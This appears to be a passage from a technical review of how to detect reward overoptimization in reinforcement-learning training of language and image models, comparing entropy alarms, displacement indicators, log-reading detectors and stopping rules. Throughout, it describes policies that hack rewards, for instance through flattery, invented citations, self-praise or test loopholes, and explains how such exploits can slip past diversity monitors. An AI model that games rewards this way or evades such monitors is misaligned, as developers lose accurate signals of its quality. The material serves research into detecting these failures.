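When the error is light-tailed and independent of the gold reward, Kwa and colleagues conclude that average gold reward grows without limit as the KL penalty weakens, provided the gold reward has no upper limit. Their proof assumes the infinite limit it is meant to establish, but the covariance formula supports the conclusion wherever the exact solution to the training problem exists. Exponential reweighting keeps the error and the gold reward independent, so the covariance of gold and proxy reward equals the variance of the gold reward, which is never negative.

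The same division appears when one selects answers that score above a threshold, as best-of-n roughly does. When errors are independent of the gold reward and their tails are heavy enough, almost every answer above a very high threshold is there because of a huge error, and the average gold reward of these answers is no better than before selection. When the tails are light enough, the average gold reward grows without limit as the threshold rises.

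Independence is the least plausible of these conditions. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that real errors seem to violate it, and give an example in which the error averages zero at every level of gold reward but varies only when the gold reward is between −1 and 1. Selection by the proxy then favors answers from that range. The paper gives the limiting gold reward as 0, but it should be 1, because answers with gold reward near 1 need the smallest error to reach a given high proxy score. With either limit, optimization stops helping even though all the tails are light. Kwa and colleagues think that such dependence, not heavy tails, explains the falling gold reward in Gao and colleagues' experiments.

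### Do real reward models have heavy tails?

Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and one based on Pythia 1.4B. They used both to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and used Starling to score 16,000 short texts by Llama 7B-chat as well. The Pythia model's scores for random tokens looked roughly normally distributed, as did Starling's scores for Llama's texts. The distribution of Starling's scores for random tokens was ambiguous, but Llama's texts are closer to what a policy would write.

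Random sampling provides little information about extreme scores, so the researchers also searched for token sequences that Starling overrates. The best one scored 2.24, and its log-probability under Llama was about −1,340. A policy that produced it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from Llama and gain less than 0.03 in average reward. In the worked example, the same 1% frequency raised average reward by 10 with a KL divergence of 0.94 nats.

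*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) also describes common open reward models as approximately light-tailed on familiar prompts, and its experiments had to make the tails heavier artificially. This is reasonable evidence that catastrophic Goodhart is not a common problem with current reward models, but it isn't conclusive. The search covered a tiny fraction of the more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences, and light-tailed scores suggest light-tailed errors but don't prove them. Developers can also rule the problem out by capping the reward, though a cap distorts tasks where huge gains are real, such as trading stocks.

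It is also unclear whether training would find these policies. A sampler will almost never draw an answer with probability e^(−100), so training would have to reach it through a series of likelier answers that each score well. Kwa and colleagues note that low-KL exploits are only one family of high-scoring policies, and expect that proxy reward and KL divergence would more likely both grow. They are more worried about developers who hold the KL divergence at a fixed value. Once the proxy reward is large, a policy with fixed KL divergence loses less proxy reward by lowering the quality of ordinary answers than by exploiting the reward less often.

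The result therefore shows that diversity can stay almost unchanged while the proxy reward rises sharply, but not that this happens in practice. The average harm is also small when 1% of answers use the exploit, unless those answers are extremely bad.

### Image models whose entropy cannot fall

In other cases diversity does fall, but the monitor measures the wrong thing. Tan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Policy Entropy Constraint Fails*, studied flow models, which turn random noise into an image over many small steps. During reinforcement learning, each step computes a mean and adds normal noise to it:

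next image = μ(current image, prompt) + σₜ√dt · ε

A fixed schedule sets the size of the noise, σₜ√dt. If the image has d dimensions, the entropy of each step is (d/2) · log(2πe · σₜ² · dt), which depends only on d and the schedule. Training changes the mean μ, which doesn't appear in the formula, so policy entropy stays the same throughout training.

The images can still become alike, because the step's mean determines how much the starting noise affects the image. Suppose one number describes an image, and the model computes it as a · z plus noise of standard deviation 0.1, where z is random starting noise with standard deviation 1. If training lowers a from 1 to 0.1, the number's standard deviation across images falls from about 1.0 to 0.14, but the entropy of the step, given z, does not change.

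Tan and colleagues trace the collapse to the policy gradient. Near the current policy, each update moves the model toward a distribution in which each image's old probability is multiplied by the exponential of its advantage. This is the same exponential reweighting as in the exact solution, applied again at every update. GRPO divides advantages by the spread of rewards, so the push toward higher-reward images stays strong even when the rewards are nearly equal.

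FLUX.dev, an open image model, was trained on 37,523 prompts with an image version of GRPO. The reward came from PickScore, a model of human preferences between images. The variance of the images fell, both in pixels and in the reward model's features. The spread of rewards also fell, but policy entropy stayed flat.

To measure diversity after training, they generated 100 images for each of 85 prompts and compared them using DINO, a general-purpose image encoder:

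| Training | PickScore | ImageReward | DINO distance | Vendi score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.226 | 1.089 | 0.70 | 5.14 |
| Ordinary GRPO | 0.243 | 1.375 | 0.54 | 2.82 |
| With a standard entropy bonus | 0.240 | 1.362 | 0.53 | 2.74 |
| With a perceptual entropy bonus | 0.239 | 1.365 | 0.69 | 4.52 |

The score from ImageReward, a separate quality model not used in training, improved along with the four other held-out quality scores, so there is no sign of overoptimization, although all these scorers may share some errors. An entropy monitor would have missed the collapse in diversity even if quality had also fallen. The case shows that entropy can fail as a measure of diversity, but it provides little evidence about the link between diversity and true quality.

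The proposed replacement, perceptual entropy, measures how much the noise in each step changes what the image looks like. It decodes the noisy result x and the step's mean m into images, passes both through an encoder φ, and computes

average of ‖φ(x) − φ(m)‖² / (2σₜ² · dt) + constant

Adding this quantity to the objective in place of the standard entropy restored nearly all the lost diversity and kept most of the gain in quality (last row of the table). Another version penalizes the policy for differences between its perceptual distribution and its fixed-noise distribution. With a small weight on this penalty, it beat ordinary GRPO on all six quality scores and raised DINO distance from 0.54 to 0.61.

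These results are good evidence that perceptual entropy responds to something that policy entropy doesn't measure. But it measures variation within a step, not between images from different starting noise. In the example with one number per image, the step's noise has the same visible effect at a = 1 and a = 0.1, so perceptual entropy would stay constant too. Comparing finished images directly would detect that collapse, but it would require generating several images for each prompt.

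### Entropy that rises as agents get worse

An alarm for falling entropy can track the wrong direction of change when the policy is an agent, a model that acts over many steps. *Cyclical Entropy Eruption* reports training runs on three tasks: household chores in a text-based world (AlfWorld), purchases on a simulated shopping site (WebShop), and answering questions with a search engine. The runs trained Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.2 models with 1 to 7 billion parameters, using GRPO and its variant for agents, GIGPO.

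Entropy first fell as the models learned the required action format. It then rose sharply and subsided, often repeatedly. Reward usually stalled or fell during these surges. In the worst case, Llama 3.2-1B on WebShop, reward collapsed to zero after a surge in entropy.

An alarm for falling entropy would have gone off during the early phase, when the agents were improving fastest, but not during the later surge in entropy. An alarm for rising entropy would have worked better, but its lead time varied. On WebShop, entropy surged before the collapse, while on AlfWorld, the reward had already levelled off when entropy rose.

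The explanation begins with how similar an agent's attempts are. Successful and failed attempts at a task share most of their actions and formatting, so the model represents them in nearly the same way, and lowering the probability of one lowers that of the other. If attempt j has advantage Aⱼ and gradient gⱼ, the log-probability of attempt i changes at a rate proportional to

Σⱼ Aⱼ · (gᵢ · gⱼ)

Suppose a sample contains one success with advantage +1 and a gradient of length 1, and one failure with advantage −1 and a gradient of length 2. If the cosine between the gradients is 0.9, the success changes at a rate of 1 − 1.8 = −0.8, so it loses probability even though it was rewarded. The failure loses more, at 1.8 − 4 = −2.2. The lost probability goes to attempts outside the sample, including garbled ones, and entropy rises. More varied attempts interfere less with each other, so training can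 again raise the probability of the successful ones until they become similar enough to start another surge.

An intervention supports this account. The researchers added a second training objective that makes the representations of successful and failed attempts easier to tell apart. Entropy became smoother, and average WebShop success over three runs rose from 67.1% to 77.0% for Llama 3.2-3B. For Qwen2.5-7B, success rose by less than one point, which is within the variation between runs.

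On AlfWorld and WebShop, an agent earned 10 for completing the task and nothing for failing, with a penalty of 0.1 for a badly formatted or invalid action, so the reward that fell was not a learned proxy. If the gold reward is task success, the training reward and the gold reward fell together, which makes the collapse a failure of optimization rather than overoptimization.

Some of the damage does resemble reward hacking, however. During entropy surges, agents repeated sentences more often and chose product attributes that were not on the page. When these attempts still completed the task, they earned the full reward, so training reinforced the bad habits, which often persisted after entropy fell. If people also care about clear and truthful reasoning, task success is only a proxy that doesn't measure the harm from these habits.

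### Exploits with many wordings

The most ordinary way for an exploit to leave diversity intact requires neither extreme scores nor unstable training. A reward model may overrate a feature that can accompany almost any answer, such as a compliment to the user. Let p be the share of answers with the feature. Whole-output entropy is then

h(p) + p · (entropy of answers with it) + (1 − p) · (entropy of answers without it)

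where h(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p), which is never more than 0.69 nats. If answers with and without the compliment are equally varied, at 210 nats, then raising its share from 1% to 100% lowers entropy from 210.06 to 210. Ten independent features of this kind could change entropy by at most 6.9 nats, or about 3%. The KL divergence is somewhat more sensitive. For the single compliment it reaches log 100, or 4.6 nats, if nothing else in the answers changes.

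The exploit itself can also be varied. A policy can invent a different false citation for every claim, or praise each user in new words, so answers that use the exploit may have more entropy than honest ones. The hacking answers that Huang and colleagues sorted by hand were slightly more varied than the normal ones. A preference for long answers can also raise whole-output entropy. If answers grow from 300 to 450 tokens at 0.7 nats per token, whole-output entropy rises from 210 to 315 nats while average token entropy stays the same.

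Varied wording can hide a shared template as well. Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *RAGEN-2*, write X for the prompt and Z for an agent's reasoning, and use the identity

H(Z) = I(X; Z) + H(Z | X)

Ordinary entropy monitors track H(Z | X), the variety of reasoning Z for a given prompt X. The mutual information I(X; Z) measures how much the reasoning reveals about which prompt it belongs to. Suppose there are 64 equally common prompts, each with its own four equally likely lines of reasoning. H(Z | X) is log 4, or 1.39 nats, and the mutual information is log 64, or 4.16 nats. If the policy then uses the same four equally likely lines for every prompt, H(Z | X) is still 1.39 nats, but the mutual information drops to zero. Wang and colleagues call this template collapse.

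The mutual information estimate uses the likelihood of each sample of reasoning under every prompt in a batch. One version counts how often a sample is most likely under the prompt that produced it. With 64 prompts, random guessing would pick the right prompt 1.56% of the time. The calculation needs no extra samples or second model.

In the main training runs, with Qwen2.5-3B, this measure fell well before task success did, while entropy stayed high. Across runs with different settings, the best version had a modest rank correlation with task success, but in the right direction (+0.39, compared with −0.11 to −0.14 for the entropy measures). Because the reward came from the tasks themselves, the study shows that the measure can give early warning of worse performance, but not of a growing gap between a learned reward and the true objective.

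Wang and colleagues blame prompts on which all attempts get similar rewards. These prompts give the policy little to learn from, while the KL penalty and the entropy bonus keep acting on it. Training only on prompts with varied rewards raised peak success on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, from 12.9% to 28.9%. But the explanation is incomplete. The KL penalty pulls the policy toward the reference policy, whose reasoning presumably depends on the prompt, so it is not obvious why the penalty would erase that dependence.

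### Measures that would have caught each case

No diversity measure would have caught every case, and some failures need a different sort of measurement altogether:

| Case | Quiet or misleading measure | Measure likely to react |
|---|---|---|
| Rare answers with enormous scores | Entropy, mean distance | Spread and maximum of the proxy reward |
| Image model with similar outputs | Policy entropy | Distance between finished images, reward spread |
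| Agent with entropy surges | Alarm for falling entropy | Task success, rate of repeated sentences |
| Shared reasoning templates | Entropy within each prompt | Mutual information with the prompt |
| Feature added to varied answers | Token entropy, mutual information | Count of the feature, distance from the reference policy's answers |

In the example with an exploit that scores 1,000, the standard deviation of the proxy reward rises to about 100. A batch of 1,024 answers would contain around ten exploits, so a developer checking the highest-scoring answers would find one immediately. If the exploit appeared once in a million answers, only 0.1% of such batches would contain it. The average reward in most batches would not change either, so training would almost never reinforce the exploit. The spread of rewards fell in the image model, though, so a monitor would have to watch for both increases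 and decreases.

Mutual information would miss a compliment added to every answer, because the rest of the text would still identify the prompt. Counting works if someone knows what to count, as OpenAI did with its creature words. A broader option is to measure displacement. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) represents each answer as a vector s inside a reward model and computes its squared Mahalanobis distance from the answers of the supervised model:

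d² = (s − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (s − μ)

Here μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of the supervised model's vectors. In one dimension, a shift of two standard deviations with no change in spread raises the average d² from 1 to 5. The paper reports that its indicator, which is based on these distances, tracked when outlying answers emerged. It treats a higher value as more severe hacking.

Distance from the supervised model is not enough alone to establish overoptimization, since a policy that has learned to give much better answers has also moved away from that model. A team can use the distance to choose which answers to examine, but it needs a better judge to determine whether they are exploits or improvements.

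## Diversity signals for stopping a training run

A stopping rule needs a measurement, a threshold, and an action to take when the measurement crosses the threshold. It also needs a test on runs with known outcomes, including healthy runs. Most published proposals describe the measurement, threshold, and action in detail but include only part of the test.

### Entropy alarms and rollback

*Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training: What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026) lists symptoms that a developer may see on a training dashboard, with a first check and a remedy for each. If entropy collapses and then explodes, the developer should check entropy, the standard deviation of rewards and answer length. The remedy is Clip-Cov, one of Cui and colleagues' methods for limiting updates on the tokens most responsible for the fall in entropy. If the reward rises while held-out evaluation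 falls, the developer should check the components of the reward and audit the model's behavior. The remedy is to make the rest of the reward depend on whether the answer is correct.

Overoptimization matches the second symptom, and neither the first check nor the remedy for that symptom involves entropy. Verma encountered both problems. In one run, reward climbed for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell, and in a search agent, entropy collapsed at step 30. The book uses only verifiable rewards, such as unit tests, so it doesn't test an entropy alarm on a learned reward model.

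*Long-MDR* gives a procedure for detecting and recovering from entropy collapse in research agents that make 75 or more tool calls per task. The developer logs entropy and the reward for completing the task. If entropy keeps falling while the reward plateaus, the developer restores the last checkpoint from before the collapse, including the optimizer state. Training then resumes with a stronger entropy bonus and a lower learning rate until the reward reaches a new plateau. The paper uses this procedure instead of a permanent bonus because the model already explores a great deal early in training, and extra pressure to explore can interfere with learning from new successes.

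The plateau condition keeps the rule from stopping healthy runs in which entropy falls because the policy is improving. It also makes the rule miss typical overoptimization, in which the proxy reward is still climbing. In the earlier example with 100 ordinary outputs, 100 good ones and one exploit, the proxy reward more than doubles while entropy drops steeply. The reward levels off only when the exploit makes up more than 90% of the outputs.

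In this example, a late rollback would still recover a good policy. The last checkpoint before the steep fall in entropy has a gold reward of 0.55, close to the peak of 0.59. But if training resumes against the same flawed proxy, the policy moves toward the exploit again, though more slowly.

Without the plateau condition, the rule would stop healthy runs too. In the exact solution, entropy and proxy reward follow the same course whether or not the proxy is right, so no thresholds on these two signals can separate healthy runs from overoptimized ones.

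*Long-MDR* illustrates its rule with one intervention, comparing the original run with a second one that resumed from step 20 with a stronger entropy bonus and a lower learning rate. The second run's validation score at step 25 came from an evaluation that allowed 75 tool turns. Validation scores continued to improve, but the comparison cannot show how much the trigger contributed. A control run could make the same changes at step 20 without waiting for an alarm.

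### Alarms for displacement

Two other indicators measure how far outputs have moved from the supervised model's answers, not how diverse they are. Both rely on the special reward model that *InfoRM* (Miao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduced.

An ordinary reward model can base its score on any feature of an answer, including irrelevant ones. InfoRM compresses the prompt and answer into a short vector (128 numbers in its best setting) and computes the score from that vector alone. Its training objective rewards vectors for predicting human preferences and penalizes any other information they carry. Answers that exploit a reward then tend to be outliers among these vectors.

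The first indicator, the Cluster Separation Index (CSI), takes three steps:

1. Sample answers from the policy and group their vectors with DBSCAN, a clustering algorithm that finds the number of groups itself.
2. For each group Cᵢ, compute its center and the distance dᵢ from that center to the nearest answer of the supervised model.
3. Add up the distances, weighting each by the number of answers in the group: CSI = Σ |Cᵢ| · dᵢ

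If 100 sampled answers all repeat one answer from the supervised model, every distance is zero, so the CSI is zero even though the policy has no diversity left. If the 100 answers fall into ten groups, each 5 units from the nearest supervised answer, the CSI is 500. The more diverse policy therefore gets the worse score.

In the clustering step, DBSCAN leaves isolated answers outside every group, and the paper's pseudocode appears to pool them all into a single group. If they lie in opposite directions, their common center may fall among the supervised answers, and the index would then miss them.

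Miao and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model against an ordinary reward model and computed the CSI with InfoRM. On a set of prompts that ask for help, the index jumped between steps 600 and 700, as outliers appeared, and stayed high. GPT-4 labelled answers as overoptimized if they were excessively cautious, ignored the user's request, or contained repetitive and meaningless text. Most of the answers with this label were far from the supervised model's. When InfoRM supplied the reward instead, the index stayed much lower.

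This is good evidence that the index detects certain kinds of exploit, but the run had no gold reward to show when quality peaked. The paper acknowledges that its monitoring has some delay. A team also needs to train InfoRM even if it uses another reward model for the reward, because outliers among an ordinary reward model's vectors did not reliably correspond to overoptimized answers.

An appendix turns the CSI into an automatic stopping rule. Let Δₜ be the absolute change in the index since the previous evaluation. Training stops when

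Δₜ / (average of all earlier changes) > 10

The appendix does not report a test of the rule, and whether the rule stops training depends heavily on how often the team evaluates. Suppose that earlier changes average 10 and the index then rises by 200. If the rise occurs between two consecutive evaluations, the ratio is 20 and training stops. If it is spread evenly over four intervals, the first ratio is 5 and the later ones are smaller, so training continues. A steady drift never triggers the rule, however far the policy moves, because every change equals the average. The rule could also stop a run whose answers suddenly moved back toward the supervised model's, since it ignores the direction of change.

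*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, a later paper from the same group, replaces the clusters with a significance test. It computes each answer's squared Mahalanobis distance from the supervised model's answers. If the vectors for the supervised answers follow a k-dimensional normal distribution, their squared distances follow a chi-squared distribution with k degrees of freedom. This gives each new answer a p-value, the probability that a supervised answer would lie at least as far out. The Mahalanobis Outlier Proportion (MOP) is the share of answers with a p-value below a threshold such as 0.01.

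The MOP's baseline should be about 1%, the share of the supervised model's own answers expected to count as outliers. But the paper discards extreme supervised answers before fitting the distribution, which could raise the true baseline. A team should therefore measure the baseline on fresh answers from the supervised model.

The MOP can also be insensitive to a shift in a single direction. With 128 dimensions, the outlier threshold is a squared distance of about 168. Moving all answers by two standard deviations along one dimension raises the MOP from 1% to only about 2%, and moving them by six raises it to about 40%. In a one-dimensional space, a shift of two standard deviations would raise it to 28%. The paper applies a further mapping to the vectors, so the MOP's sensitivity in practice may differ.

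In tests on four language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, the MOP fairly consistently stayed low early in training with an ordinary reward model and rose sharply later. GPT-4's preference for the policy over the supervised model also declined in the later stages. Answers that GPT-4 did not label as hacking remained close to the supervised answers, which suggests that ordinary improvement would not trigger a warning. This evidence is stronger than the evidence for the CSI, although GPT-4 looked only for familiar kinds of hacking. The MOP's lead time is uncertain because the results do not establish whether it rose before GPT-4's preference declined.

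The later paper also casts some doubt on the CSI. On one model and dataset, Mahalanobis distance clearly separated hacking answers from normal ones, but Euclidean distance, which the CSI uses, did not.

### Detectors tested against a known starting point

To measure how early an alarm is, researchers need to know when the run went wrong. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes CHERRL, a training environment built for this purpose. A judge model gives each answer a clean score against a written list of criteria. A second judge checks for a chosen feature and adds a bonus of 0.5 if the feature is present. The four features were specific words, blessing phrases, praise for the answer itself, and a fixed format.

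Eight runs trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on instruction-following tasks and health questions, each with a bonus for one feature. In six of them, the policy learned to exploit the bonus, and the proxy reward rose while the clean score levelled off or fell. In the other two, the policy never found the bonus.

Wang and colleagues date the onset of hacking with two signals: the average gap between the proxy and clean scores, and the share of high-scoring answers that contain the feature. The onset is the first step at which both smoothed signals pass their thresholds. They repeat this with 12 pairs of thresholds, take the most common onset step as the reference, and report the full range.

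Neither signal measures a fall in quality. The gap is exactly 0.5 for each answer with the feature and zero for every other answer, so the average gap is half the share of answers with the feature. The onset therefore marks when the feature becomes common. On a health benchmark, the untrained model scored 42.8. The policies that exploited the word and blessing-phrase bonuses improved to 44.4 and 43.2, but the policy without a bonus reached 47.4. The self-praising policy fell to 36.1.

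The environment allowed the researchers to test an agent that reads training logs. It sees the prompts, answers, proxy scores and scoring criteria at each step, but not the clean scores or the bonus. The agent compares early checkpoints with late ones, forms a hypothesis about a shortcut, writes code to count it, and narrows down when it began. A simpler monitor, also a language model, examines each step's outputs separately:

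| Run | Reference onset (range) | Log-reading agent | Step-by-step monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions, self-praise | 478 (478–492) | 482 | 332 |
| Instructions, specific words | 116 (115–161) | 132 | 169 |
| Instructions, format | 301 (301–443) | 383 | 283 |
| Health, specific words | 91 (91–95) | 86 | Missed |
| Health, blessing phrases | 68 (68–79) | 75 | Missed |
| Health, self-praise | 460 (460–466) | 454 | Missed |

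The agent's errors total 120 steps, 82 of them from the format run, where onset was gradual and the agent's estimate falls within the reference range. The simpler monitor missed all three health runs. With access to the proxy scores, it still missed three runs, and its total error on the other three rose from 217 to 300 steps.

These results show that comparing outputs over time is more informative than judging each step alone. They are less useful for deciding when to stop a run in progress, because an agent that compares early and late checkpoints has the benefit of hindsight. All six runs in the comparison involved hacking, so they can't be used to estimate a false-alarm rate.

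The comparison doesn't include an entropy or diversity alarm, but CHERRL would be suitable for testing one. The two runs in which the policy never found the bonus, and the runs trained without a bonus, could serve as healthy controls. The test should also count recurring phrases, since a policy can repeat a favored word or a line of self-praise with almost no loss of diversity.

The onset also varied from step 68 to step 478, so no single stopping point suits every run. Features that already accompanied good answers in the first 60 steps tended to take over sooner. Wang and colleagues measure this association with an odds ratio, which is above one when good answers contain the feature more often than bad ones. Across the six runs, the rank correlation between the odds ratio and the onset is −0.83. Six runs is a small sample, but the pattern is plausible because training that reinforces good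 answers also reinforces the features that accompany them.

### Asking a policy about the flaws in its reward

The policy's own knowledge of its reward provides a rival early sign. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (PRIME), Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) trained several models on programming problems with an incomplete set of tests. The tests had three known loopholes, one of which let a program pass by returning an object that counts as equal to anything. A complete set of tests provided the gold reward.

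At each checkpoint, the researchers showed the model a fixed set of programs that passed the incomplete tests and failed the complete ones. They asked the model whether each program solved the task, whether the tests would accept it, and how it could exploit the tests. Two judge models scored the replies from 0 to 5. The PRIME score is the share of programs for which all three replies scored at least 4.

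The PRIME score crossed 0.35 near step 124, about 40 steps before hacking became sustained, which the researchers define as hacking in at least 25% of outputs in two consecutive evaluations. The score also provided information that the current hacking rate did not. Among checkpoints with hacking rates below 5%, those with a high PRIME score had an average hacking rate of 37% twenty steps later.

But the share of gold tests passed had peaked at 0.49 near step 100. Measured from that peak, PRIME's lead time is about minus 24 steps, meaning the signal came after the peak. Quality fell before outright hacking became common because the policy first wrote more programs that passed the incomplete tests but only some of the complete ones. Checking programs against the complete tests every 10 steps and stopping after two consecutive declines would have ended the run at about step 120, ignoring noise.

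Some parts of the score rose much earlier. The model's ability to judge whether a program was correct crossed its threshold near step 27, and its ability to predict the test results crossed near step 47. Both abilities could also develop in healthy training, so they are weak grounds for stopping. Reasoning about exploits crossed its threshold near step 103. The researchers could detect a matching pattern in the model's internal activations from about step 96, but they derived that pattern from a checkpoint at step 200, which a team would not have during the run.

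Beigi and colleagues also switched a hacking policy to the gold reward. Hacking fell from 40% to 3% of outputs, but the PRIME score stayed near 0.73, so an alarm based on the score would have kept going off. The alarm would still have been informative, because hacking returned to 25% within 22 steps when the flawed tests came back. The score therefore measures the policy's capacity to exploit the reward more than how often it currently does so. Using the score also requires examples that pass the proxy and fail a better test, and a team that has the better test can apply it to the policy directly.

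### Adding a quality check to a diversity alarm

Take an invented set of 100 runs, of which 20 overoptimize. A diversity alarm catches 16 of them but also goes off in 40 of the 80 healthy runs. A second rule stops a run only if held-out quality has fallen as well:

| Rule | Correct alarms | False alarms | Overoptimized runs missed | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diversity alone | 16 | 40 | 4 | 29% |
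| Diversity and held-out quality | 14 | 8 | 6 | 64% |

The combined rule misses two more overoptimized runs but stops 32 fewer healthy ones. It is the better choice unless missing an overoptimized run is more than 16 times as bad as stopping a healthy one.

Most of the improvement comes from the quality check. If this check worked equally well on runs without a diversity alarm, using it alone would catch 17.5 overoptimized runs on average and stop 16 healthy ones, so 52% of its alarms would be correct. Also requiring a diversity alarm raises this share to 64% but catches 3.5 fewer overoptimized runs.

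The diversity alarm may be more useful for deciding when to run a quality check. If the check requires human judges, the team could check only the runs that set off the alarm, which would reduce the number of checked runs from 100 to 56. That reduction depends on healthy runs keeping their diversity, and the invented figure of 40 false alarms may be too low. Entropy fell sharply in all 11 of Cui and colleagues' healthy runs. If the alarm went off in all 80 healthy runs, the team would have to check 96 runs, and the alarm would eliminate only four checks.

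### When the diversity measure becomes a target

A diversity measure is useful as an alarm only while changes in it track overoptimization. Once developers add the measure to the training objective, the policy earns reward for any change that raises it, even one that doesn't affect the substance of its answers.

If developers reward mean embedding distance, a policy that gives the same advice in eight sampled answers could raise its reward by adding a different irrelevant sentence to each. If each sentence contributes an unrelated component that makes up a quarter of the embedding's squared length, the mean distance would rise from 0 to 0.25, although the advice would still be the same in all eight answers. Similarly, random synonyms would raise token entropy, and rare words would raise a count of distinct words.

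*Long-MDR* runs a milder version of this risk after each rollback. The stronger bonus is meant to make an agent try different lines of research, but it rewards entropy over the tokens the agent writes. An agent could earn the bonus by varying its phrasing while making the same searches. Entropy would then stay high and would not trigger the next rollback. A count of distinct searches or sources would be a more independent check, because the bonus does not directly reward it.

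Displacement measures have the same weakness. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* introduces a training penalty proportional to the Mahalanobis distance, the same quantity from which it computes the MOP. A low MOP in a run with the penalty is therefore partly a result of the penalty itself, and is weak evidence that hacking has stopped. GPT-4's comparisons are better evidence because the penalty does not target them. In these comparisons, Llama 2 7B trained with InfoRM and the penalty won 28.2%, lost 24.2% and tied 47.6% against InfoRM alone on prompts that ask for help. On prompts that test harmlessness, it won 39.2% and lost 16.3%.

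Choosing among finished runs by their diversity score is also a form of optimization. If ten runs are equally diverse and their scores differ only by normally distributed measurement error, the highest score will be about 1.5 standard deviations too high on average. Rescoring the chosen run on a fresh sample of answers removes this bias. It would not detect that a run scores well because irrelevant sentences make its answers look diverse, so a team should also keep at least one different kind of measure that it uses for neither training nor model selection.

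### Reading diversity, proxy reward and quality together

The evidence supports using diversity alongside the proxy reward and a quality check that the policy is not training against, such as human ratings, a complete set of tests, or a judge model that does not share the reward model's known biases. The team should use the same prompts, sampling temperature and number of samples at every checkpoint.

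The quality check can also raise false alarms. Verma reports that a ranking of models based on 36 samples changed when the sample grew to 500. At 50% accuracy, the standard error is 8.3 percentage points with 36 questions and 2.2 points with 500. Stopping after two consecutive declines is risky with this much noise. If true quality is constant and the errors are independent, any three evaluations in a row have a one-in-six chance of showing two declines, and a series of ten has a 77% chance of doing so at least once. Requiring a drop larger than the measurement error would prevent most of these alarms but would cause some delay.

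With a reliable check, the three measurements suggest different responses:

| Proxy reward | Held-out quality | Diversity | Likely explanation | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rising | Rising | Falling | Healthy training with narrowing | Continue, unless variety is itself a goal |
| Rising | Falling | Falling | Overoptimization with narrowing | Stop and look for recurring phrases or formats |
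| Rising | Falling | Steady or rising | Overoptimization through a varied exploit | Stop and read the highest-scoring answers |
| Flat | Flat | Falling | Convergence or premature collapse | Stop, or roll back and encourage exploration |
| Falling | Falling | Rising | Unstable training | Roll back and lower the learning rate |

The first two rows differ only in held-out quality, so the team should use that measurement to decide whether to stop. Diversity helps the team find the cause and choose a remedy. After stopping for overoptimization, the team should restore the checkpoint with the best held-out quality rather than choosing one by diversity, which may have started falling long before that point or may not have fallen at all. It should correct the reward before resuming, because more training against the same flawed proxy is likely to reproduce the problem.
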